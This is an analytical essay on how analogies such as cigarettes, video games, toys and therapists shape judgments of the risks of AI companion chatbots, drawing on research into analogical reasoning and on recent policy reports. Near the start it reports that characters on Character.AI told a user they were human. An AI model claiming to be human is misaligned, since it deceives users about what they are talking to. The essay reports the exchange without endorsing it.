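# How the choice of analogy shapes judgments about the risks of new AI products

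## Why new AI products are judged by comparison

People judge the risks of a new AI product largely by comparing it with things they already know. They do this because consumers, journalists, regulators and researchers have to take some view of the product when there is still little record of how it affects its users. Psychologists call this analogical reasoning, which means assuming that what is true of a familiar thing is also true of an unfamiliar one. Scientists have relied on it for centuries. The eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley called analogy "our best guide in all philosophical investigations", though *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that quotes him, comments that he may have overstated the case. Analogies are difficult to apply to AI products because one product can resemble several things at once, and people who start from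 different resemblances expect different harms and ask for different remedies.

One example is Character.AI, an online service where people chat with invented or historical characters. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) describes a business model in which users write the characters and pay for memory, faster responses and newer models. *The Ticker Tape* (Phillips) reproduces exchanges from November 2026 in which someone asked characters on the service whether they were human. One replied that she was, though time travel could make her feel otherworldly, and a simulated Oscar Wilde claimed to be "quite human".

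A software engineer can reasonably call a chatbot character a tool, a program that works well or badly. To someone who talks to the same character every evening, it is a companion, and the worry becomes deception, or grief if the company alters the character. It can also be seen as a toy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions in which fun and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing to use them. *AI-Powered Teddy Bears for Kids Are Here* (Prada, 2026) reports that companies now sell AI companions inside teddy bears. A user who talks to the character about their depression is treating it as a therapist and may expect the confidentiality a therapist would provide.

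Others see an addictive product, as in CNA's *If AI is addictive, who is responsible* (2026). *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five popular companion apps, found game-like features and many dark patterns, which are interface designs that push users towards choices they would not otherwise make. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, describes chatbots as the latest of many media that alarmed parents when they were new: "Every wave of new technology triggers a legislative reflex".

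### Why judgment comes before evidence

Direct evidence takes time to gather, and the products change in the meantime, as Amy Orben of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell complained in *Science* in 2025. In the University of Cambridge's account of their paper, Matias says technology products change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, so a study can be out of date before researchers finish it.

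Some of the harms people fear also develop too slowly to show up in an afternoon of testing. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) argues that dependence on an AI companion can build up gradually over many conversations, whereas safety systems often look for acute danger in a single exchange.

Other harms are rare. According to OpenAI figures cited by Bengio and colleagues, around 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. About half of all random samples of 1,000 users would include none of these people (0.9993 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.50), so a researcher who found no cases in a study of that size would have learned very little. The figures also don't show how many of these people were unwell before they used ChatGPT, and Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbot use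 causes any particular mental health condition.

Legislators must decide whether to act before these questions are settled. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Ambrose counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American state legislatures by August 2026. A Virginia legislative commission's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* describes emotional and relational harms that correlate with chatbot use in adults and minors, and notes that scientific evidence on minors is limited.

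Ordinary users face a similar problem. According to *From tools to thieves* (2025), people often struggle to put into words what they think of a system as complex as AI, especially when they have little experience of it. The study therefore collected metaphors, gathering more than 12,000 over twelve months from a nationally representative American sample, according to *Metaphors for AI*, Making Science Public's survey of recent work.

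Regulators who refuse all comparisons until the data are in tend to fall back on the nearest existing category. Eom and colleagues note that companion apps affect mental health without counting as medical devices, and foster a dependency like that of social media without coming under social media rules. Regulators therefore often treat them as "general wellness apps", a class that presumes low risk and triggers minimal oversight. This classification is also a comparison, though nobody had to argue for it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes a general "analogy trap" in which policymakers fit AI into inherited categories such as software, infrastructure or platform, each of which captures some of what AI does and hides the rest.

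Judging new AI products by comparison can reasonably be defended when people do it openly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts historical case comparisons, along with modelling and simulation, as legitimate grounds for policy before anyone has observed the harm. It uses the history of oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data only to support a point about disclosure, and states that it does not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

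### The terms

Every comparison has a *source*, the familiar thing, and a *target*, the new thing under judgment. If someone compares a companion chatbot to a cigarette, the cigarette is the source and the chatbot is the target. Psychologists often say "base" instead of "source". In the glossary of *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012), for example, plumbing is the base when a teacher explains an electric circuit as a plumbing system.

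An *analogy* compares two things to infer that what is true of one (the source) is also true of the other (the target). For example, someone might reason that because cigarettes are hard to quit, companion chatbots will be too. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) stresses that such inferences are not guaranteed to be true and need to be checked against what is already known about the target. A *metaphor* describes one thing in terms of another, but does not necessarily infer anything from the comparison. A columnist who calls a chatbot "digital nicotine" has made no prediction, though readers may well infer that the chatbot will be hard to quit.

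A *disanalogy* is a difference between source and target that weakens the inference. For example, a chatbot does not deliver a drug as a cigarette does. Writers on AI governance often take nuclear weapons as a precedent, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. A disanalogy of that size does not necessarily make a comparison worthless. The same review found that scholars mostly use the nuclear case in ways that do not depend on similarity, such as borrowing precise vocabulary for strategic rivalry.

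In forecasting, a *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone groups a new case with to estimate how likely some outcome is. A forecaster could group a talking teddy bear with toys or with internet-connected microphones. The *base rate* is the share of cases in that class in which the outcome occurred. If manufacturers had recalled 4 of 200 earlier talking toys (the numbers are invented), the base rate of recall would be 2 per cent.

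### Five questions inside "is it harmful?"

Whether a product is harmful involves at least five questions: what kind of harm it might cause, how likely that harm is, what alternative the product should be compared with, who is responsible, and what remedy fits. People argue as though these were a single question, but a comparison that helps answer one may be useless for another.

The harms people look for in an AI product depend heavily on the role they have in mind for it. They look for wrong answers from a tool, and for heartbreak and manipulation from a romantic partner. These expectations can lead them to overlook other harms. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted users' accounts of AI companions from seven Reddit communities into ten roles, including soulmate, philosopher and coach, and looked for signs of behavioural addiction. Disruption of daily life and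 offline relationships appeared more often with the coach than with the romantic partner. Few people who started from the word "coach" would have looked for that harm. The researchers inferred the signs of addiction from users' own stories, without clinical diagnoses.

Estimates of how likely harm is depend on both the reference class and what counts as harm. Eom and colleagues distinguish among ordinary irritation (such as with a clumsy interface), conditions that may lead to injury over time (such as deepening dependency), and injury that has already happened. Someone who compares the chatbot with a cigarette will tend to count dependency itself as harm and estimate a high likelihood, while someone who compares it with a friend may see no harm, since people depend on their friends. *From Reliance to Overreliance* warns against treating every emotional attachment as damage, which treats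 close relationships with AI as an illness, and against ignoring repeated patterns of dependence, which can hide the warning signs of something worse.

People often judge a new AI product against an alternative they don't mention. Calling a chatbot a therapist invites comparison with a trained clinician, while calling it a toy presumably invites comparison with other toys. General-purpose chatbots compare badly with clinicians because they respond inconsistently to prompts about suicide. But many users have no clinician, and their realistic alternative at night may be nobody at all. Bengio and colleagues report that purpose-built chatbots have small to moderate benefits for depression, partly because they are available around the clock.

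An analogy that assigns responsibility sensibly for one AI product may not do so for another. Making Science Public describes a radiology paper in which Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch argue that words like "assistant" and "friend" shift responsibility away from the doctor, whereas "tool" keeps it there. That seems right for a hospital, where the doctor has training and a professional duty. Calling a companion app a "tool" leaves responsibility with a user at home who has neither. Eom and colleagues, who interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, object to this outcome. They say the companies control whether a relationship continues and on what terms, while users bear the consequences when it changes or fails.

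The comparison people choose also shapes the remedies they propose. People who think of a chatbot as a kind of broadcaster want rules about what it may output. Those who compare it to social media tend to propose age checks and warnings about time spent, and those who see an addictive product may want to change its design or the business model behind it. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, accepts a comparison for one question and rejects it for the next. Ambrose treats earlier alarms over new technology as a guide to how legislators behave, but still holds that recent child suicides establish a clear need for effective rules. Ambrose rejects social media as a guide to the remedy, arguing that the two kinds of platform differ vastly and that age verification and outright bans failed to target the risks even on social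 media.

### Maas's survey of 55 analogies

The fullest catalogue of comparisons for AI is Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in 2023. It lists 55 analogies from expert, policy and public debate, along with the issues each one brings to policymakers' attention, and sorts the analogies into five groups by the aspect of AI they describe.

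| Group | What the analogies describe | Examples, with the issues they bring forward |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Software (bugs, open-source development); black box (opacity, lack of accountability); alien (incomprehensibility, deception) |
| Operation | How AI works | Agent (goals and incentives, harmful interactions among agents); pattern-matcher or "stochastic parrot" (bias, mimicry without understanding) |
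| Relation | How people relate to AI as a possible subject | Tool (reliability, engineering); animal (liability, protection from abuse); moral patient (the welfare of the AI itself) |
| Function | How people use or could use AI | Companion (privacy, over-trust, human dignity); advisor, including therapist (confidentiality, loyalty to the user); weapon (proliferation, the laws of war) |
| Impact | Unintended risks, benefits and side effects | Societal pollutant (damage to the quality of information); source of unanticipated risks (preparedness for rare disasters); driver of shifts in public values |

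The grouping helps explain why some arguments about chatbots don't get resolved. "Tool" belongs to the relation group and "companion" to the function group, so a person who insists that Character.AI is only a tool and a person who calls it a companion may not be contradicting each other, since the first is denying that anybody is there and the second is describing what people use it for. Maas calls the list non-exhaustive. Because it deals with AI in general, it has no entry for the toy, the cigarette or the comic book, which all come up when people argue about a particular product and a particular child.

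Maas argues that a metaphor or analogy cannot, in some sense, be "wrong", only more or less tenuous, and more or less suitable for a given set of values or regulatory purpose. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises his example of the word "product", which suggests that existing law on product safety and consumer harm can deal with AI. This framing is useful to an official who wants a dangerous device taken off the market, but much less useful for risks that arise during development, or for damage to fundamental rights that no one would naturally call a consumer harm.

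This position is sensible, but it needs a limit. Maas supplies most of one when he warns that analogies can mislead by attributing to a technology characteristics it does not have. Even if an analogy as a whole is neither true nor false, particular claims people draw from it can be false. In lawsuits over AI image generators, for instance, artists have called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of the pictures they were trained on, and critics of the comparison reply that current models store no such copies. Whether they do depends on the software, regardless of anyone's regulatory purpose.

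## How a comparison carries a conclusion from one thing to another

An argument by analogy uses a familiar thing, the source, to draw a conclusion about a new one, the target. The source has certain features, P, and an outcome, Q. The target also has P, so people conclude, sometimes falsely, that it probably has Q or something like it. For example, someone might argue that companion chatbots will be hard to quit because cigarettes are. Here P might be the quick relief that both provide, and Q the difficulty of quitting.

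"Probably" is often too strong a word for the conclusion of an analogy. The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, prefers "plausibly", meaning only that the conclusion has some support. The amount of support varies. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, and the prediction comes close to a proof because equations of the same form describe both. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid had very little support when he suggested, by analogy with the Earth, that other planets might have life. He pointed out that they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons.

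Counting likenesses is an unreliable way to tell strong arguments from weak ones. John Stuart Mill proposed roughly this method in the nineteenth century, reasoning that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the chance that they share a further one is 0.9. But nobody can say what counts as a single property. "Runs on a phone" is one likeness between a chatbot and a video game, or three if someone lists the screen, the notifications and the app store separately. The count is also open to bias, since an advocate of the comparison will list likenesses and a critic will list differences. And many likenesses have no bearing on the conclusion.

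### Structure-mapping

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that people interpreting an analogy give some likenesses more weight than others. She distinguished attributes, which describe one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). Relations can also connect other relations, as when the sun's attraction of the planet *causes* the planet to revolve. Gentner called these higher-order relations, and they are central to her theory.

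Her main example compares an atom with the solar system. The person pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, and looks for relations between the sun and planet that also hold between the nucleus and electron. At this stage the person discards attributes such as the sun's color, and so doesn't conclude that the nucleus is yellow.

The person then has to choose which relations to carry over. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people who compare an atom to the solar system carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner attributes this to what she calls the systematicity principle, people's preference for relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. The gravitational force between the sun and a planet depends on their masses and the distance between them. Each body's acceleration is this force divided by its own mass, so the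 lighter body does most of the moving, and temperature has no effect on any of this. In the atom, the force depends on electric charges instead of masses, but the lighter body still does most of the moving.

Finally, if a relation belongs to the connected system in the source and is missing from the corresponding place in the target, the person projects it onto the target. Gentner's example is "heat is like water", used to explain why a warm house cools in winter. The listener knows that water flows out of a punctured vessel, pairs the water with heat and the vessel with the house, and infers that heat will flow out of the house. The listener may also know that the vessel has a lid, but doesn't carry the lid over because it isn't part of the causal explanation.

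The same steps apply to the cigarette. The smoker pairs with the chatbot user, the cigarette with the chatbot, and the tobacco company with the app company. In both cases a person uses a product repeatedly and a company earns money from it. On the cigarette side, nicotine wears off, the smoker craves more, and the craving leads to another cigarette. Projecting this connected system onto the chatbot gives the prediction that users will crave it. But nicotine has no obvious counterpart in the chatbot, so anyone who does the mapping carefully has to find one or accept that the first step is missing.

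Clement and Gentner (1989), in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, tested whether people prefer connected systems. They wrote stories about imaginary things, such as creatures called Tams that grind minerals from rock with their underbellies, and robots that collect data with probes. Two facts about the robots matched facts about the Tams equally well. Both sometimes stop using their underbellies or probes, and neither can use them in a new place. Only one of these facts had the same cause in both stories. In one version, both stopped because they had exhausted the spot they were on. The Tams could not work on a new rock because their underbellies had adapted to the old one, while the robots' probes were too delicate to survive the journey.

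Twenty-four students rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each fact supported the analogy. The fact with the shared cause averaged 6.28 and the other 4.89. Another 24 students, who read only the robot stories, rated the two facts almost equally important (5.22 and 5.31), so the facts' importance within the stories did not explain the preference. Some students chose the fact without a shared cause. Those who defended that choice on causal grounds had often invented a matching cause that was not in the story. Someone already convinced that chatbots are like cigarettes could invent a counterpart for nicotine in the same way.

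Structure-mapping is a theory of which inferences people draw, and Gentner says in the 1983 paper that accepting an inference is separate from drawing it. Gentner writes in a 2025 encyclopedia entry that people should check an inference against what they already know about the target, make sure that the pairings are consistent and, if they have a goal, make sure that the inference is relevant to it.

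### Likenesses across and causes within

In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse provided a way to lay out such arguments. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes her method as a table with the source in one column, the target in the other, and corresponding features side by side. *Horizontal* relations run across the table and are the likenesses and differences between the two things, such as Earth and Mars each having at least one moon. *Vertical* relations run down each column and connect features within one thing, mainly as cause and effect. An example would be a moon helping its planet to support life.

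This layout shows that Reid's argument is weak because all of his evidence is horizontal. He gave no reason to think that orbiting the sun, turning on an axis or having a moon had produced life on Earth, so he could not say whether the same features would produce it elsewhere.

Hesse required the vertical relations in a good scientific analogy to be causal, and required that no essential property or causal relation of the source be known to be absent from the target. Bartha thinks both conditions are roughly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and asked whether lightning would also be attracted by pointed metal. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth, but they occurred together in the laboratory, and that was enough reason to run the experiment. Bartha also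 objects that Hesse judges whether a difference is essential without asking what the analogy is for. When a chatbot is compared to a cigarette, the absence of smoke is decisive if the conclusion is about lung cancer but hardly matters if it is about dependence.

### Bartha's two tests

In *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha (2009) starts from the vertical relations and applies two tests. The first, *prior association*, is whether the source shows a clear link between the shared features and the outcome. The second, *potential for generalization*, is whether the same kind of link could hold in the target, which requires that no known difference blocks it.

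The link determines which features matter. According to Kenny Easwaran's review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha calls a feature "critical" if the link depends on it and "secondary" if it does not. An argument makes its conclusion plausible if the two things share at least one critical feature and no critical feature is known to be missing from the target. Secondary features can only make a plausible conclusion somewhat stronger or weaker. This standard is lenient, because one shared critical feature can be enough even if nobody knows whether the target has the others. The leniency worried Easwaran for much of the book, though one of Bartha's later arguments largely reassured him.

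The conclusion can change as people learn more about either of the things being compared. The case for life on Mars weakened when scientists found that the planet lacks liquid water and an atmosphere like the Earth's, and recovered when they found that it had both several billion years ago. Some researchers have conjectured that life on Earth began in tide pools. If they are right, the Moon was critical after all, and the case for life on Mars is weaker because its moons are too small to raise tides.

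Bartha also distinguishes arguments by the direction of the link. Many run from cause to effect. Beta-blockers, for example, slow the heart in animals by blocking the receptors for adrenaline. Adrenaline acts on the human heart in the same way, so the drugs should slow it too. Other arguments run from effect to cause, as when a parent sees a teenager unable to put a chatbot down and concludes that something in it must work like nicotine. According to Easwaran, for explanatory arguments of this kind Bartha also requires that the proposed cause would produce the observed effect if it were present. The parent would have to identify the nicotine-like feature and show that it could keep a teenager talking.

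### A chatbot, a cigarette and a video game

The table applies these ideas to a companion chatbot, with cigarettes and video games as alternative sources of the analogy. The entries in the third row are hypotheses about chatbots.

| | Source: cigarettes | Source: video games |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | Frequent use, often alone or under stress; quick relief; a seller who profits from repeat use | Software on a screen; invented characters; use for fun; rewards for returning; paid extras |
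| Causal link in the source | Nicotine wears off and leaves a craving that the next cigarette relieves, so smokers continue; the smoke they inhale causes disease | Rewards keep some players at the game for longer than they intended, and the hours come out of sleep, schoolwork and time with other people |
| Counterpart in the chatbot | Conversation relieves loneliness, the loneliness returns when the chat ends, and the user comes back; nothing corresponds to the smoke | Game-like features lengthen conversations, and the hours come out of the same activities |
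| Disanalogies | No drug and no smoke; some conversations do the user good | A chatbot can discuss the user's own life, remember confidences and profess affection; many games involve other human players |
| Projected harm | Dependence and difficulty stopping, but no counterpart to lung cancer | Lost sleep and neglected work or friendships |

The cigarette column contains two arguments, one about disease and one about dependence, and the one about disease is weaker. It passes Bartha's first test, since smoke does cause cancer, but fails the second, since a chatbot produces no smoke. Cigarettes are frightening in large part because they cause disease, and a person can be dependent on something that does little damage. To show that dependence on a chatbot is as bad as smoking, someone would therefore have to identify a separate harm that continued use causes.

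The argument about dependence is harder to judge. If smokers become dependent specifically because nicotine produces craving, the argument fails, because a chatbot delivers no nicotine. A defender can describe the cause more generally, as relief that wears off and leaves the person wanting more. Gambling supports the defender's case, because psychiatrists recognise a gambling disorder although gamblers take no drug. But the evidence about cigarettes gives less support to this general version, because it is largely about nicotine and does not establish that every kind of temporary relief leads to dependence. The general version therefore relies on gambling at least as much as on cigarettes.

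The video-game comparison has almost the opposite problem. Companion apps clearly contain the critical feature, game-like rewards. But it is less certain that these rewards harm players than that nicotine causes craving, since people who play all night may have been sleeping badly or feeling unhappy before they took up the game. The comparison also doesn't cover some of the harms people fear most from companion chatbots. For example, few games give players advice about their own lives, so experience with games doesn't help anyone estimate the harm from bad advice.

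### Why one shared cause outweighs many shared traits

A companion chatbot shares many more features with a video game than with a cigarette, but that settles very little about whether people become dependent on it. A cigarette made of sugar has the shape of a real one, comes in a similar packet and is held in the same way, while a nicotine pouch looks like a tiny teabag and goes under the lip. Yet the pouch is the addictive one, because it contains nicotine. For lung cancer, the relevant cause is smoke, which neither product produces.

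A shared trait helps predict an outcome only if the two are related. Suppose that 50 of 100 apps reward users for returning every day, and that 40 of these 50 keep their users up late, compared with 5 of the 50 without rewards. An app picked at random then has a 45 per cent chance of keeping its users up late. Suppose also that cartoon mascots are equally common in all these groups. Learning that a new app has a mascot leaves the estimate at 45 per cent, and so would learning ten more traits that are just as unrelated to the outcome. Learning that it rewards daily use raises the estimate to 80 per cent.

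Business decisions raise the same issue. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* considers a drone manufacturer that plans to charge clients by the flight hour. Rolls-Royce's practice of charging for jet engines by the hour is a better match than razors and blades, because Rolls-Royce also keeps the equipment, bears the risk and earns money only when the equipment is in use. Razors and blades may come to mind first because they too involve a durable product and recurring payments, but razor companies make their profit on the blades, whereas the drone company would have to pay for parts and maintenance itself.

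Two things can also share a feature that helps prevent the outcome. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests there might be life on Mars. Mars today is frozen too, so it is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But cold hinders life, so ancient Mars was probably more hospitable. Bartha uses this case to argue against the idea that a more systematic match always makes an argument stronger.

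People seem able to take causes into account when they reason by analogy. *Analogical Inferences in Causal Systems* (Myers and Gentner, 2017) describes an experiment in which Lee and Holyoak told participants about an animal with blocked oil glands. Two of its features tended to cause the blockage and a third tended to prevent it. Participants judged a second animal most similar to the first when it had all three features, but most likely to have blocked glands when it had only the two that tended to cause the blockage.

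Lee and Holyoak concluded that structure-mapping could not explain causal analogies. Myers and Gentner disagree, and argue that people first map the causes from the source to the target and then reason about the target in the ordinary way. In their experiment, 32 students estimated how many of 100 animals would show an effect when each animal had one cause that produced it and one that prevented it. The average estimate was 62 if the source animal had shown the effect despite two preventive causes, and 47 if it had shown the effect with two productive causes and one preventive cause. The students had apparently inferred that a cause able to overcome two preventive causes could overcome one. When the researchers replaced the familiar preventive cause with a new one, the average fell from 62 to 49, close to an even chance.

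This result suggests a limit to the comparison with cigarettes. Many smokers continue despite high prices and health warnings, which is evidence about how well those measures curb smoking. It is weak evidence about how well a restriction never applied to cigarettes, such as software that ends every conversation after an hour, would curb chatbot use.

### Does the comparison add anything?

If the conclusion depends only on the causal link, the source of the analogy may seem unnecessary. Suppose researchers had established that any product that briefly relieves loneliness and then leaves people lonelier makes them dependent. If they then showed that a companion chatbot has both effects, they could conclude, without mentioning cigarettes, that it makes people dependent. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* accepts that, as a point of logic, the analogy is irrelevant once a general rule is available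 as a premise.

*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) discusses a related view, held by the philosopher John Norton, that particular facts justify each analogical inference, rather than any general form of argument. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that the moon had mountains, because mountaintops on Earth catch the light in the same way. On Norton's account, the inference was justified because light and shadow behave alike on the Earth and the moon.

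Bartha replies that Norton's account fits only some cases. Often the investigator is still trying to discover the shared fact, so the argument cannot start from it. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds against muscle spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S. Previously only morphine had been seen to do this, and the two drugs had similar chemical structures. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then humans showed that it did. He had no general rule connecting curved tails with pain relief, but the comparison with morphine gave him a reason to test for that effect among the many a new compound might have.

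Companion chatbots are closer to Schaumann's case than to Galileo's, because the general rule about relief and dependence is still a conjecture. Comparing them to cigarettes gives researchers a hypothesis specific enough to test, but it can also narrow what they look for. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as resonating like tuning forks, and for years they looked for musical patterns in the light atoms give off. Quantum theory eventually gave a different explanation. Similarly, researchers who start from cigarettes will measure craving, but may not think to measure users' grief when a company changes a character.

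The comparison also gives its hypothesis some initial plausibility. Bartha defends this with an argument about shopping for a used car, which reassured Easwaran. If one car is still a live option, and a second shares some of the features the buyer cares about and is not known to differ in any of them, the second should be a live option too. The buyer has reason to go and look at it, but not yet to buy it. Easwaran's general point is that an analogy gives people reason to investigate a conclusion but does not confirm it, largely because the analogy consists of old evidence. People knew that cigarettes were addictive before companion chatbots existed, and repeating the fact adds no observations of chatbot users. People who think of beliefs as probabilities can let the comparison influence their starting estimate, before any data come in.

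For the companion chatbot, researchers would investigate whether users' loneliness returns after a conversation ends, and whether those who feel it most come back soonest and find it hardest to stop. If they found all of this, the results would support the claim about dependence directly, without the comparison to cigarettes.

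## Why one comparison comes to mind before another

People can test only the comparisons they think of. A parent who sees a talking teddy bear will probably think of other teddy bears before a phone line to a company's computers, although the phone line may be the better guide to some of the risks. Psychologists distinguish *surface similarity*, which is likeness in looks, names or setting, from *structural similarity*, which is likeness in how the parts of a thing affect one another, above all in what causes what. A good inference needs structural similarity, but experiments since 1980 have found that which comparisons come to mind depends heavily on surface similarity.

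### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Without help, 4 of 50 students found it.

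Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would blow up a large force but let small groups pass, so he divides his army and sends the groups down different roads to arrive at the same time. In one experiment, students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of recall, and then tried the tumour puzzle. The researchers told 12 students that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of them solved it. Of the 15 who weren't told this, 3 solved it, and Gick and Holyoak thought it likely that only one of those had noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the general's story about equally well, so most of the students who weren't told had the solution in memory but didn't think to use it.

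When the researchers left out the irrelevant stories, 43 per cent of students found the answer before any hint and 76 per cent had found it by the end. According to Pedone (2001), about 10 per cent of people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments generally solved the problem unaided, 30 per cent solved it with the story, and roughly another 50 per cent solved it after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that students with the hint did significantly better.

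The story also made students less likely to suggest other solutions. Among those who knew from the start that it might help, only 2 per cent suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 28 per cent of students who had read no story. One student said he liked his first solution so much that he found it hard to think of others.

Some comparisons led students to ideas that could not work. Gick and Holyoak asked another group to solve the general's problem before they saw the tumour puzzle. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another, 10 later suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21 students. Spreading the rays out fails because they still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. Someone who first thinks of a talking bear as a toy could check for loose buttons and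 never ask where the recordings go, or could trust an age label designed to warn about small parts.

### Hawks, eagles and computers

The fortress story has almost no surface similarity to the tumour problem, so these experiments could not show how much surface similarity matters. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) varied surface and structural similarity separately. Thirty students read 32 short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

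About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any of the old ones that came to mind. One new story kept Karla's plot but replaced the characters with two countries. One country fires badly aimed missiles that miss the other, which then offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises never to attack again. Another kept a bird and a hunter but changed the plot. An eagle gives away her feathers in return for a promise of safety, and the hunter later shoots her with a bolt fitted with them.

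On average, students recalled the original story 78 per cent of the time when the new story had similar characters, and 44 per cent of the time when it had the same plot but different characters. When they then rated how well each new story matched its original as a basis for prediction, they gave higher ratings to the stories with the same plot. In two further experiments with other students, the gap in recall was even larger.

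| What the new story shared with the original | Recall, first experiment | Recall, second | Recall, third | Rated soundness, out of 5 (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, events and plot | not tested | 56% | 62% | 4.41 |
| Characters and events | 78% | 53% | 52% | 2.70 |
| Events and plot | 44% | 12% | 7% | 4.16 |
| Events only | 25% | 9% | not tested | 2.58 |

In the third experiment, even stories that shared only their characters with the original reminded students of it 17 per cent of the time, more often than stories with the same events and plot. In a fourth experiment, students could use plot to tell good matches from bad ones when the researchers showed them the candidates, so they had not simply missed the plots. Gentner and colleagues therefore proposed a two-stage model, named after the saying "many are called but few are chosen".

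Holyoak and Koh found a smaller difference in 1987, using versions of the tumour puzzle. Surface and structural similarity had about equal influence on whether students thought of the earlier story. Gentner and colleagues suspect that people busy solving a problem discard unhelpful memories before reporting them, which would make surface similarity look less important than it is. Even in Holyoak and Koh's results, surface similarity had a good deal of influence on whether students thought of the story, but it didn't affect whether they could use the story once they had it in mind.

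Expertise helps mostly after a comparison has come to mind. In a 1988 study by Novick, expert mathematicians often thought first of problems that were only superficially similar, as novices did, but they rejected them faster. If this holds for product safety, an experienced inspector will also see the bear and think "toy", but will notice sooner how it differs from an ordinary toy. People may also be able to improve which comparisons come to mind first. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues report in *Reviving inert knowledge* (2009) that people recall structurally similar events more readily after drawing an abstract principle from an analogy.

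### Munich, Korea and Vietnam

Irrelevant similarities to a familiar example can influence people's judgments even on subjects they know well. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students to recommend a response to a fictional international crisis. Some versions of the crisis included irrelevant details that recalled Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, and others included details that recalled Vietnam. People usually cite Munich as a reason to resist an aggressor early and Vietnam as a reason to stay out. The details influenced what the students recommended. Gilovich also asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional who played in the same position.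 All of these groups were small.

Personal history also affects which comparison comes first. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* notes that people are most likely to reflect on major events that affected their own lives, such as wars and depressions, and that politicians apply the lesson of Munich with little regard for context. A legislator who has spent ten years on social media bills will presumably compare a chatbot to social media first.

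Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, examined the same habit among the officials who took the United States into Vietnam. Khong used interviews and declassified documents to argue that analogies to Korea and Munich shaped the officials' decisions. Some historians think instead that the officials used these analogies to justify decisions they had made for other reasons. *Analogies at War* attributes the officials' mistakes partly to surface similarity and partly to perseverance, the tendency to keep a belief despite contrary evidence.

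George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out the main difference between Korea and Vietnam in 1961. Korea had been an open invasion, he argued, while Vietnam was a revolution with strong anticolonial overtones, and the French had already lost there. President Kennedy told him he was crazy. Ball repeated his case in a long memorandum in October 1964. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, his colleague William Bundy then wrote 42 pages on Vietnam that contained "all the apparent heresies" he could think of but did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments. American combat troops landed the following spring. This fits Khong's account but doesn't prove it, since officials may leave an argument unanswered because they lack time or fear the political consequences, not only because an analogy has shaped their thinking.

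### Cues that designers choose

New AI products come with cues of this kind. Plush fur brings toys to mind. A human name suggests a person, and so does a typing indicator, the row of moving dots that messaging apps show while somebody is writing. An app store's category also matters, since the same chatbot will look like a game under "Entertainment" and like a treatment under "Health". The experiments above used stories about hawks and generals, not chatbots, so applying their results here is an extrapolation. But these cues are all surface features, and users meet them before they have any reason to think about risk.

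Relying on surface similarity is usually sensible because things that look alike often work alike. Furry toys, for example, have nearly always been full of stuffing. The habit fails when a manufacturer keeps the old exterior but changes what is inside, as with talking toys. A talking bear's fur is still good evidence about whether the bear will catch fire, but it provides no evidence about what the bear will say.

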